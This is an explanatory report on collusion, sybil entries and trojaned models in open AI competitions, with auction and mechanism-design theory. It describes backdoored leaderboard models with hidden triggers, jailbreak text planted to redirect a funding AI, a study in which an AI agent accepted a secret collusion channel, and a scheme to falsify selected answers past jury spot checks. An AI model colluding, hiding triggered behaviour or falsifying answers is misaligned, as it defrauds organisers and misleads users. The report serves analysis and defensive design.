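# Collusion and trojaned entries in open competitions among AI submitters

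## Open competitions among AI models and three ways to cheat them

An open competition among AI models accepts models, programs or lists of answers from outsiders, scores them by a published rule and rewards the best. Machine-learning researchers have long used such contests to learn which methods work. Buyers now consult them when choosing a model, and one open-source funding scheme uses a competition to decide how much each project should get. Good work can come from anywhere, but the organiser usually knows little about who is behind an entry or what a model will do outside the test. So it matters whether these competitions still work when entrants coordinate, enter twice under different names or hide something in the model.

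In this report, an entry is one model, program or list of answers. The submitter is the account that sends it in, and the owner is the person or firm that controls the account. Much of the trouble starts when one owner controls several submitters.

### The parts of a competition

A competition of this sort is defined by who may enter, what the organiser scores, who does the scoring, and what the winner gets. The common types differ mainly in the last three.

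| Type | What the owner enters | Who scores it | What the best entry gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark leaderboard | a model, or its answers to a fixed test | an answer key | rank |
| Voting arena | a model that answers visitors' prompts | visitors, who compare two answers at a time | rank |
| Prize contest | answers, a trained model or code | a private answer key, sometimes human judges | money |
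| Auction among agents | a program that bids for its owner | the auction's rule, from the bids alone | the item on sale |
| Jury-checked answer market | answers to far more questions than people could check | a jury, on a small sample | money, and influence over a decision |

AI leaderboards vary in how open they are to outside submissions. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 leaderboards for generative and related models, and its table lists 13 that accept outside models. Nine of those 13 score entries on a benchmark, and eight of the nine publish the test data, so submitters can see it beforehand. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, also lets submitters send in scores they have computed themselves.

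The risk of cheating also depends on what the submitter hands over. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a guide for contest organisers, orders the options by level. At the lowest level, the submitter sends only predictions for the test items. At the next, the submitter sends a trained model and the organiser runs it. At a higher level, the submitter sends the learning code and the organiser does the training too. The guide favours code over predictions, partly because code leaves less room for cheating. But it says that training today's large models on the contest platform has become infeasible, so organisers fall back on models that the submitters trained elsewhere. This is a problem because a model trained out of the organiser's sight can carry hidden behaviour.

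When entries are scored against an answer key, submitters who can try repeatedly will tune their entries to the key. The usual remedy is a holdout, a set of test items that submitters never see before the final scoring. Escalante and colleagues recommend a public ranking during development, then a single final submission on fresh data, and think this practice has largely solved the problem. Their rule of thumb for the size of a classification test is to divide 100 by the winner's expected error rate, so an organiser who expects the best entry to get 10% of items wrong should reserve about 1,000 items.

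Voting arenas rank models by public votes instead of an answer key. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, which had over 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models, and then picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses which two models the visitor compares. Most arenas turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each model a strength score. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model's rank therefore depends on both who votes and which other models are in the pool.

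The rewards can be large. The 2025 round of a contest on abstract visual puzzles drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For 2026, ARC Prize offered $2 million across three tracks. It runs the entries without internet access and requires competitors to publish their code before they learn their official private scores. Escalante and colleagues warn that a big prize also attracts people who care more about the money than the science and who may break the rules or quietly exploit a loophole. A high rank can be as valuable as cash, because users download what ranks well. The least familiar reward is influence over a decision, which needs a longer example.

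### Buterin's proposal

In *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a jury-checked market for answers. It is meant for decisions that involve too many questions for people to handle, say a million. The main application, Deep Funding, estimates how much of the credit for a piece of software belongs to each of the other pieces it relies on, and divides grant money accordingly.

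Anyone may submit answers to all the questions, produced by whatever model they like. A human jury answers about a hundred. Submitters do not know which ones the jury will take, so they have to do decent work on all of them. This is a spot check: the jury judges a small sample and the mechanism scores each entry on that sample. The mechanism then looks for the blend of entries that comes closest to the jury. Write a_i(q) for the answer of entry i to question q, and h(q) for the jury's answer. With squared error as the measure of closeness, the mechanism picks weights w_i that minimise

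Σ_q ( Σ_i w_i · a_i(q) − h(q) )²

where q runs over the questions the jury answered, no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. The same weights then do two jobs. They produce the final answer to every question, including the 999,900 or so that no juror looked at, and they split the reward, so that an entry with weight 0.3 collects 30% of the money.

The rule rewards an entry for what it adds to the others rather than for its own accuracy. Suppose the jury's answers to two questions are 10 and 20, entry A gave 8 and 22, and entry B gave 14 and 16. A is closer on both questions and would take the whole reward in a contest with a single winner. But the two entries' errors run in opposite directions, and a weighted average with two-thirds on A and one-third on B matches the jury exactly, so B receives a third of the reward.

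Buterin also said that submitting answers somebody has already submitted should earn nothing. Whether the formula achieves this depends on how it treats ties between identical entries.

Closeness can be measured in different ways. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, who work on the scheme, report that one version uses squared error on logarithms and another uses Huber loss, which penalises outlying answers less. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez, writing as a participant, lists the choice of measure as an open problem because it greatly affects what both the modellers and the funded projects receive.

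Buterin's main reason for preferring an open market to one good model that answers all million questions is security. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes his September 2025 warning that if a single AI hands out the money, people will plant a jailbreak plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can. (A jailbreak is text that gets a model to disregard its instructions.) An attacker who knows which model decides can keep trying until something works. In an open market, the same text has to fool several different models at once. A model that is fooled loses weight once the jury looks at an affected question, and a rival that resists gains that weight. Buterin argues that the market brings variety among the models and gives their builders and outside observers a motive to find such faults quickly.

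The other reason is cost, which Buterin discussed in a November 2024 post on what he calls info finance, where one starts from a fact one wants to know and designs a market to reveal it. In the passages reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, he argues that small markets fail because no skilled person will spend time on a question for a few hundred dollars of profit. AI traders will, so he thinks markets with as little as $10 of volume could give fairly good answers.

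ForkLog also reports two objections from Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the crypto company EigenLayer. He argued that a market has no truth to find about which project most deserves funding, because that question never settles the way an election does. He also expected developers to fix jailbreaks fairly soon, which would remove much of the reason for avoiding a single AI. The proposal partly answers the first objection, since entrants need only predict what the jury would say. But the results can then be no better than the jury's judgment, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that jurors in the first pilot disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. A hundred jury answers also seem few compared with the thousand or more that the rule of thumb for ordinary contests would often require, though that rule concerns classification and applies only loosely here.

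### What a good rule guarantees

Economists call a rule incentive compatible when each participant does best by being truthful, which here means bidding what an item is worth to them or submitting the answers they believe. In the strong form, being truthful is best for each participant whatever the others do.

The standard example is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 wins and gains the bidder $20. Any other winning bid would lead to the same price, while a bid of $70 would lose the auction and forgo that gain. If the best rival bid is $120, an honest bid loses, and a bid of $130 would win at a loss of $20. Bidders have no reason to misstate the item's value to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but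 not the price they pay if they do.

This argument applies to one bidder at a time and depends on three assumptions: the bidder has made no deal with the others, bids under one name, and cares only about the item. If the first assumption fails, the seller can receive less. For example, if three bidders value the item at $100, $80 and $50 and bid honestly, the price is $80. If the second bidder agrees to stay away, the price falls to $50, and the first two bidders can share the $30 that the seller loses. Two bidders who do this form a bidding ring.

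### A partner, a second identity, a hidden trigger

Collusion occurs when entrants coordinate to raise their joint gain at the expense of the organiser or other entrants. In a prize contest, this may be as simple as two teams secretly sharing code. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* and DrivenData's *Code submission format* both forbid private code sharing outside a team. Collusion can fail because the partner has to agree and then keep the bargain. When the entrants are AI agents, the agents themselves may make that agreement. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents in a competitive game a secret channel to another player. In the published examples, Claude 4.5 refused and GPT-4.1 accepted, though the two models acknowledged that the tool was unfair at nearly the same rate (87.5% and 90%). Newer models have since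 replaced both, so the result is better evidence that agents can differ on this than of what current ones would do.

An owner can cheat without anyone else's consent by entering under a second identity, called a sybil. A copy or near-copy of an entry is a clone. Where submissions are limited, a second account doubles the number of tries. Extra entries can also improve an owner's odds when luck affects the result. If 20 entries are equally good and chance picks the winner, each owner wins one time in 20. An owner who adds four more entries, different enough to succeed on different samples, holds five of 24 and wins about one time in five. Yeung and colleagues say that Deep Funding's original contest had this fault, because builders could submit several models and collect on whichever turned out accurate. Their redesign asks participants to stake money on their answers.

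Zindi and DrivenData ban multiple accounts, and Zindi also counts members' earlier submissions toward a new team's submission limit. In voting arenas, extra entries can do harm even if they don't win. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic voting, strategic prompting and "strategic nomination", which means choosing what to enter for its effect on other models' rankings. The study used LMArena data without manipulating the live site, and found that these tactics could change models' rankings substantially.

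The last threat requires control of a model's training. A trojaned entry, or backdoored model, behaves normally except when it encounters a trigger, which is an input or condition that its builder chose. According to Suri and colleagues, the model must show the hidden behaviour when the trigger appears, rank well, and stay useful enough in general to avoid suspicion. Their example is a model that responds negatively whenever a prompt mentions Amazon. The builder can start from a good public model, so a high rank need not take much original work.

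This threat differs from the others in motive, because the builder may not care about the prize and may only want people to use the winning model. Many people might use it. Suri and colleagues found that one individual's compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was downloaded 304,000 times in May 2025, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's original. They do not suggest that anything was wrong with that version, but the figures show how readily users download a model from a stranger.

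Strictly speaking, a list of answers has no trigger, but an owner can get a similar effect by training a model to falsify its answers to a few chosen questions and answer the rest well. Spot checks are unlikely to catch this. If an owner falsifies 100 answers out of a million and a jury checks 100 at random, the jury has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the false ones.

A hypothetical example based on Buterin's mechanism shows how the threats combine. Suppose a round divides $350,000, the sum Yeung and colleagues announced for one, among 98 projects, and an owner runs a project that deserves 1% of it, or $3,500. The owner trains a model that predicts the jury well but gives this project 11% and scales all the others down in proportion. Jurors in Deep Funding compare projects in pairs, and the ratios between the other projects have not changed, so only a comparison that includes the owner's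 project can expose the entry. If the entry earns a weight of 0.2 and the honest entries all give the project 1%, the project gains two percentage points, or $7,000. The owner submits a variant under a second account, which raises their combined weight to 0.3 and the gain to $10,500. A partner whose entry holds another 0.2 agrees to inflate the same project for a cut, and the gain reaches $17,500, on top of any prize money the entries earn. With 100 random comparisons, the jury would have about an 87% chance of seeing the project at least once, but one odd answer among a hundred may count little against an entry when jurors themselves disagree so often. An organiser who found and closed the second account would reduce the gain only to $14,000.

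## Theorems on one owner with several entries

An organiser who wants one entry per owner must be able to tell owners apart. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers that know nothing about one another share work and storage. Such a network often gives the same task to several machines in case one is faulty or hostile, but this precaution fails if those machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur proved that one participant can always pass as several unless a trusted authority vouches for identities or the system meets conditions that are unrealistic at large scale.

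Two identities can show directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one machine needs for one. A participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest one can therefore pass as ten. If the tests take place at different times, a participant can take them one after another on the same machine and collect any number of identities. Asking accepted identities to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because if three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit any number of others.

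A contest organiser is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it can act as the authority itself. But Levine, Shields and Margolin (2006), in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, point out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. Computational puzzles would be a poor substitute because AI developers' computing power varies enormously. So the organiser can pay for identity checks or look for a rule under which extra identities bring no profit, which is the subject of most of the theory.

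### How a second name breaks a sound auction

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule extends the second-price auction to several goods. Bidders state what each combination of goods is worth to them, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value that everyone else gets. With a single item, this payment is the second-highest bid. If every bidder bids under only one name, honest bidding is best whatever the others do.

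Suppose a rival bids 10 for goods A and B together and nothing for either alone, while an attacker values the pair at 8. If the attacker bids honestly under one name, it loses and the rival pays 8. If the attacker instead enters under two names, one bidding 9 for A and the other 9 for B, both win because their bids total 18. Without the first name, the rival would win the pair and the other bidders would get a value of 10. With it, the second name wins B and they get 9. The first name pays the difference, 1, and by the same calculation so does the second.

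The attacker paid 2 for a pair worth 8. The seller received 2 instead of 8, and the goods went to the bidder who values them less. If the attacker had bid 10 under each name, it would have paid nothing, because each name's bid lowers the price charged to the other.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example in which the attacker would win anyway and uses a second name only to pay less. The attacker values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. The attacker pays 12 when bidding under one name and 10 when bidding under two, 5 for each good.

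They call a rule false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is best for every bidder, whatever the others do. This is the strong form of incentive compatibility, extended to cover bidding under extra identities. They prove that no false-name-proof rule for selling several goods in combinations can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

A small example shows how their proof works. A rival offers 12 for the pair of goods, A and B. A second bidder wants only A and values it at 10, and a third wants only B and values it at 10. An efficient rule gives A and B to the two single-good bidders. Each would still have won with any bid above 2, so a truthful rule can charge each of them at most about 2. If one bidder who values each good at 10 and the pair at 20 replaces these two, that bidder must also get the pair for about 4 or less, or they would bid under two names instead.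 A bidder who values each good at 5 and the pair at 10 should lose to the rival under an efficient rule, since 12 is more than 10. But this bidder can claim a value of 20, take the pair for about 4 and come out about 6 ahead, so the rule is not truthful.

The rival in these examples wants the goods only as a pair. This matters because Yokoo and colleagues showed that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is false-name-proof when the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never makes a bidder give up another whose price has not changed. Identical units qualify if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Hours of computing time sold to AI agents might meet this condition, but an agent that needs either eight processors at once or none would violate it.

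An auction can also resist false names by giving up guaranteed efficiency. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents such an auction, which produced more total value in simulations than selling everything as one bundle. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) shows that a condition called subadditivity identifies the allocation rules that can resist false names.

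An auction that resists false names can still be vulnerable to bidding rings. Yokoo and colleagues describe one in which no bidder can gain by using a second name, but two real bidders can cut their payments from 8 each to zero if each understates their interest in one good.

### The single item

With only one item on sale, the second-price auction already resists extra names: a second bid from the same owner can raise the price but can't lower it. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, asked whether any other rule does. They set five requirements:

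- A bidder who bids zero never has to pay.
- The rule always hands over the whole item.
- Only the bids matter, and the names attached to them make no difference.
- Honest bidding is best for each bidder, whatever the others bid.
- A bidder who bids honestly can't gain by adding one more identity, whatever that identity bids.

They proved that only the second-price auction with ties broken evenly meets all five. The theorem also covers an item that the organiser can divide, where a bidder's chance of winning becomes a share of the item.

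The proof starts with one bidder who values the item at u, facing a crowd who all bid a lower amount v. Suppose the rule sometimes gives the item to someone in the crowd. The high bidder can then add an extra name that also bids v. If n names now bid v and the high bidder's own name wins with probability x_n, the extra name wins with probability (1 − x_n)/n. The requirements together imply that a name never pays more on average than its bid times its chance of winning, so the extra name brings its owner at least (u − v)(1 − x_n)/n. The trick is unprofitable only if the arrival of one more bid at v costs the high bidder at least that much elsewhere:

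U(n − 1) − U(n) ≥ (u − v)(1 − x_n)/n

where U(n) is the high bidder's expected gain against n bids of v. Now add up these losses as the crowd grows. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite total, but the high bidder has only a finite gain to lose. So 1 − x_n must get as close to zero as one likes, which means that the highest bidder wins almost for certain against some very large crowds.

This also settles the case of two bidders. The argument applies to any bid above v, so the high bidder's gain against those crowds is at least u − v. Extra rivals only reduce the gain, so it must also be at least u − v against a single rival. Under the other requirements, if the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and u, the high bidder gains u/2 on average. That is also the average of u − v, so the gain must equal u − v, and the lower bidder can never win. Pan and colleagues then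 extend the result to any number of bidders by induction.

The theorem is a problem for an organiser who wants to spread the winnings. A lottery among serious bidders would give smaller ones a chance, but it also gives each of them a reason to buy more tickets under other names. Pan and colleagues mention concert promoters who sell tickets below the market price and cap purchases per buyer, and resellers who get round the cap with extra identities. The theorem also covers procedures with several rounds or unusual kinds of bid, provided they reach their outcome by strategies that are best whatever the others do. Pan and colleagues show that a simple sealed-bid rule could reach the same outcome as any such procedure, and the theorem applies to that rule.

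Their first exception is a sale of several identical units to bidders who each want only one. With two units and bids of 10, 9 and 8, one workable rule draws two of the three bidders at random. The rule uses an ordinary auction instead if the third bid is less than half the highest. An extra name in the draw doesn't help its owner, who would have to pay for a unit they don't want.

The other exception requires only that an extra identity not be profitable on average, rather than never profitable, given what bidders believe about one another and provided everyone else is honest. Pan and colleagues built a lottery that meets this requirement. The organiser sets a ticket price that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach it, those bidders draw lots and the winner pays the ticket price; otherwise the organiser runs a second-price auction. With ten bidders whose values are spread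 evenly between $0 and $100, the ticket price is $90, a draw takes place about 26% of the time, and an eleventh name would raise the price to about $90.91. The organiser has to know how bidders' values are spread to set the price, and would have to guess this for a new kind of AI service.

Zeng (2025) reached a similar result by a different method in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*. Among auctions that always sell to the highest-value buyer and raise as much money as they can under that constraint, only the second-price auction guarantees that a buyer never gains by bidding under extra names. A first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, can guarantee that buyers don't gain on average, as long as the organiser hides the number of bidders.

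Zeng also considers fake bidders who work for the seller. He cites an estimate that they appeared in about 22% of eBay Motors listings. In a second-price auction, the seller can raise the price by placing a fake bid just below the highest one. In a first-price auction with a known number of bidders, the seller can gain by adding fake bidders, because real bidders bid more when they see more competitors. If values are uniformly distributed, each bidder bids half of what the item is worth to them when there are two bidders, and two-thirds when there are three. Hiding the number of bidders removes this incentive. This matters for any competition that the firm running it, or somebody working with that firm, can also enter.

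### Shared prizes and the cost of a name

Auction theorists often assume that a new identity is free. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, let it cost some amount c and looked at a reward R that the organiser splits equally among all the names that turn up. An owner with x names, facing y names from others, earns

R · x/(x + y) − c · x

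With R = 10, c = 0.1 and three rival names, an owner earns 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two, so a small cost does not stop owners from adding names. By their formula, four owners who all reason this way would create 18 or 19 names each and together spend about 7.5 of the 10 on them. Keeping each of the four to one name would require a cost of about 1.5 per name, which is what a second name adds to its owner's share. An honest owner would then keep only 1 of the 2.5 they receive.

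If extra names are free, the organiser can remove the incentive to add them only by shrinking the total prize as entrants join. An owner who adds a name turns n entrants into n + 1 and collects two shares, so each share must at least halve every time somebody joins. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that the most generous rule that removes the incentive pays out nR/2^(n−1) in total, where R is the full prize. Two entrants still share the whole prize, but five share 31% of it and ten share about 2%, so the rule would deter people from entering.

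The result depends on the organiser knowing only how many entrants there are. The organiser can do better if it can observe something that an owner can't multiply by opening accounts, such as money. If each entrant locks up a sum and the organiser pays in proportion to it, $100 under one name earns the same as $50 under each of two. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that such a rule favours the rich, gives everyone a reason to lock up all they have, and ignores the fact that entrants can borrow.

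They also found a problem that tests of ordinary auctions would miss. Some rules are safe when an owner controls all their names directly, but fail when the owner can commit each name to act in its own interest. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 10 minus their total output. In equilibrium each firm earns about 11.1. Splitting one firm's output between two names changes nothing, because only the total matters. But if one owner sets up two firms and commits each to maximise only its own profit, the market has three competitors that earn 6.25 each. The owner of two firms earns 12.5 in total, and the honest rival's profit almost halves.

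Mazorra Roig and Della Penna mention AI systems as delegates that could make such commitments. An owner roughly makes one by giving each account to a separate agent with instructions to look after only that account, provided rivals believe it. In the paper's example, with ten other firms in the market and a cost of 0.001 per name, a firm's best response is to run 11 names.

### Copies under Buterin's reward rule

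None of these theorems was written for Buterin's jury-checked market, where entrants submit answers instead of bids, but a single question is enough to test it. Suppose the jury's answer is 0, owner A enters +1 and owner B enters −1. The blend matches the jury's answer when each entry has a weight of 1/2, so each owner earns half the reward.

Suppose first that A submits a second copy of +1. The two answers of +1 must still have a combined weight of 1/2, and the answer of −1 must have the other half. A earns 1/2 as before, no matter how the organiser divides the first half between A's two names, so the rule works here as Buterin hoped.

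If A instead submits a copy of B's entry, the two answers of −1 need a combined weight of 1/2. The formula for the best blend doesn't determine how to divide that weight, since every split fits the jury equally well. If the organiser splits ties evenly, A earns 1/2 from its original entry and 1/4 from the copy, or 3/4 in total, while B falls to 1/4. Three copies would raise A's total to 7/8, although the copies don't improve the blend.

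Copying one's own entry can also increase an owner's earnings when someone else has submitted the same entry. If two owners both enter +1, perhaps because they used the same public model, each earns half the reward. If one of them then adds a second copy, that owner's share rises to two-thirds. This is the shared-prize case of Mazorra Roig and Della Penna. Their result implies that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this if it treats identical entries alike and always pays out the full reward.

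The organiser could give the whole weight to whichever of two identical entries arrived first. An exact copy would then earn nothing, as Buterin intended. But a copier can break the tie by changing the answers slightly. With real data the blend never fits the jury perfectly, so nearly all of the shared weight would go to whichever of two near-identical entries happened to fit the jury's sample better. A copy with small random changes would get that weight about half the time.

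Paying each entry for the harm that its removal would do makes this example worse, although it sounds fairer. Once A copies B's answer of −1, removing either copy does no harm to the blend, so both contributions are zero. Only the removal of A's +1 would do harm. If the organiser divides a fixed reward in proportion to these contributions, A receives all of it.

Sealed submission is a better repair. If nobody can see another entry before the deadline, A can't copy B's answers, and a million answers are too many to guess one by one. Sealing also removes the race to submit first. Organisers can do it at little expense, and it seems nearly essential for this kind of market.

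Sealing doesn't help against an owner who can predict an entry without seeing it. If B used a well-known public model, or entered a similar model in an earlier round whose answers are now public, A can produce something close to B's entry. Sealing also doesn't stop two owners from showing each other their answers, or one owner from entering several models that err in different directions. The owner of several models may deserve the extra money if the new models improve the blend, but the rule also pays for entries that merely duplicate what others have supplied. Rankings built from noisy votes have a related weakness, since luck can lift one of several clones above its true place.

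### Fees, stakes and identity checks

If the rule can't make extra entries worthless, the organiser can try to make them cost more than a copy can earn. Suppose entrants to a jury-checked market compete for $100,000 and one rival holds a weight of 0.2. A copy that takes half of that weight earns $10,000. An entry fee would have to be at least that high to deter it, but an honest entrant who expects a weight of 0.05, or $5,000, would then stay away. The fee would drive out the small independent models that give such a market its variety. Pan and colleagues leave open how many more good rules would be possible if each extra identity had a small fixed cost.

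A stake is easier on honest entrants because they get it back, but it works only if the organiser can catch cheats. If a copy earns $10,000 and the organiser detects half of all copies, copying loses money on average only when the stake is more than $10,000. If the organiser detects one in ten, the stake has to be more than $90,000. Few honest entrants could put that up, and those who could would worry about a false accusation, since two models built on the same public base may be similar even if nobody cheated. An organiser who requires a stake therefore still needs a good test for whether two entries are independent.

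Proof of personhood is a check that each account belongs to a different living person, for instance through identity documents, a face scan or a meeting. It addresses the problem Douceur described by supplying the authority his networks lacked. Besides the cost of checking in person, Levine and colleagues note that the authority has to discover and cancel lost or stolen identities. A contest with a thousand teams could probably manage this, but an arena with hundreds of thousands of anonymous voters would lose many of its voters.

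Even with a perfect identity check, the organiser can count only the people who enter, not the owners behind them. A company with fifty employees can present fifty real people. Pan and colleagues observe that someone can ask a friend to take part on their behalf, and Mazorra Roig and Della Penna that owners may buy identities from third parties at a price set by supply and demand. An identity check raises the cost of a second account from nearly nothing to whatever a willing stranger charges, which may be enough to protect a small prize. For a large prize, the owner has to pay the stranger and rely on them to keep quiet, which makes the stranger a partner with interests of their own.

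## Theorems on separate submitters who collude

Colluding bidders generally want different outcomes, as Pan and colleagues note, whereas a sybil owner, who bids under several names, wants the same outcome for all of them. A bidding ring must therefore choose which member will win, divide the gain, and stop the other members from breaking the deal, and a sybil owner avoids all three problems. How hard these problems are depends largely on the competition's rule.

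### A ring in a second-price auction

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 3, and the first two form a ring. If the second doesn't bid, the price falls from 8 to 3, which gives the ring an extra 5 to share. The winner still bids 10 but pays only 3, because the outsider's bid sets the price.

That high bid also protects the deal. To win, the second bidder would have to bid more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8. The second bidder could still spoil the deal by bidding 8, which would cost the partner 5. Threatening to do this may help the second bidder bargain over the split, but the second bidder would earn nothing by carrying out the threat.

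Choosing the winner is harder when members know only their own values. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) reports interviews with ring members and auctioneers and describes a scheme that solves this problem. An outsider acts as the ring's banker and first pays every member the same fixed sum. Members then report their values to the banker, who tells the one with the highest report to bid that value and the others to stay out. If this member wins for less than the ring's second-highest report, they pay the banker the difference. In the example, the winner pays 3 to the seller and 5 to the banker, for the same total of 8 as without a ring. Members do best by reporting honestly, for the same reason that bidders do best by bidding honestly in an ordinary second-price auction, and the fixed sum is a bonus for joining. The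 banker breaks even on average but can lose money on a particular sale.

Graham and Marshall proved that each member's expected gain from a bidding ring rises with the size of the ring, as long as the seller doesn't react. Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $100. By their formula, each member expects to gain about $4.17 in a ring of two and $16.67 in a ring of all three.

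The seller can respond with a higher reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. In this example the best reserve is $50 against independent bidders and about $63 against a ring of all three. With the higher reserve, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. The seller's average revenue still falls, from about $53 to $47. Each bidder also earns slightly less, about $5.30 on average compared with $5.70 if they competed and the seller knew it. But the seller has little reason to believe them if they promise to compete.

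Open entry exposes the ring, as well as the organiser, to false identities. Four members with the same spread of values would each receive a bonus of $15, so if one of three real members joins under a second name, that member collects $30 instead of $16.67, and the banker loses money on average. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that a ring is vulnerable to this if it always picks the highest-value member and shares out the whole gain. They also proved that rings can resist it and remain profitable by paying losing members less and destroying part of the money. Cheap accounts therefore make a ring of anonymous strangers less profitable, but they have little effect on a few firms that know one another.

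*Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) compares a weak cartel, whose members cannot pay one another, with a strong cartel, which can make such payments and keep newcomers out. The weak cartel can do no better than have all its members submit the same bid, so the seller's tie-breaking rule determines the winner. The strong cartel in effect holds its own auction first. As *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* points out, *Bidding Rings* assumes a fixed number of bidders who all belong to the cartel. In an open competition, a weak cartel would also have to worry about members who submit the agreed bid under several names.

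### When a partner can overbid

A ring of colluding bidders in a first-price auction gains only if its chosen winner bids low, since the winner pays its own bid. Suppose the two ring members value the item at 10 and 8, and an outsider values it at 3. The chosen winner then bids just above 3, so the other member can bid 4 and take an item worth 8 to them.

To keep the partner loyal, the first bidder would have to pay nearly 5 after the auction, which is what the partner could make by cheating. That payment would use up almost all of the ring's gain, which is only about 5, because the first bidder makes about 7 with the deal and about 2 by bidding just over 8 without it.

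*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones. An ascending auction works much like a second-price auction because the ring's chosen winner can respond to any bid from another member. Graham and Marshall object that Robinson took the ring's membership as given and assumed that members truthfully tell one another their values. The result therefore bears mainly on whether members keep a deal, and much less on how they reach one or split the proceeds. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) studied rings that include only some of the bidders. It showed that a ring that can't control its members' bids can still end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

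This creates a conflict for the organiser. For a single item, the second-price auction is the only rule that meets the requirements of Pan and colleagues and resists extra names, but it also makes rings easy to sustain. Both are true because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. An owner can't lower the price by adding a second bid, and a ring's chosen winner can, without paying more, bid high enough to deter a partner from breaking the agreement.

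For a one-off sale, a first-price auction with a hidden number of bidders may be the better compromise. Zeng's result implies that extra names bring no profit on average in such an auction, and a ring member has a reason to cheat on the ring. However, the organiser gives up the stronger guarantee, and bidders must guess what their rivals will do. The compromise is also much weaker if the same bidders compete every week.

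### Repetition instead of agreement

Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10, an outsider values it at 3, and a similar item goes on sale every week in a first-price auction. The two take turns winning at a price just above 3, so each gains about 7 every other week. If either bids out of turn, both go back to competing, which pushes the price to 10, so neither gains anything.

Let δ be the value a bidder puts on a dollar next week compared with a dollar now, including the chance that there is no next week. A bidder whose turn comes next week can cheat now and gain 7 once, or wait and collect

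7δ + 7δ³ + 7δ⁵ + … = 7δ/(1 − δ²)

Waiting is at least as good when δ + δ² ≥ 1, that is, when δ is at least about 0.62. This condition is very easy to meet in a weekly auction. When n bidders take turns, the most tempted bidder has to wait n − 1 weeks, and the condition becomes δ^(n−1) + δ^n ≥ 1. This requires a δ of at least about 0.86 with five bidders and 0.93 with ten.

Collusion can last without signed agreements or payments, as long as each bidder expects the others to follow the pattern and punish anyone who departs from it. But competing every week is also a stable outcome, so the argument doesn't explain how collusion would start.

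Private information makes repeated collusion less profitable. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) studies firms that repeatedly set prices and can see one another's prices but not one another's costs. The group would like its lowest-cost firm to make the sales. But if low-cost firms get more business, every firm has a reason to act as if its costs were low, and preventing this reduces the group's profit. Charging one rigid price avoids the problem, although some sales then go to firms with higher costs. A weak cartel accepts much the same loss when its members submit identical bids.

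By publishing less, an organiser can make it harder for colluders to punish a partner who cheats. If it announces neither the winner nor the price, a bidder who loses on their own turn can't tell whether a partner cheated or a newcomer arrived. But withholding results conflicts with the openness that gives a leaderboard much of its value. Open entry helps the organiser, because a price just above 3 attracts anyone who values the item at more than that.

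### Entries that read one another

Programs can collude in a single round if they can inspect one another first. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, developed it formally, using the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

His example uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes both players submitting a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither gains by switching.

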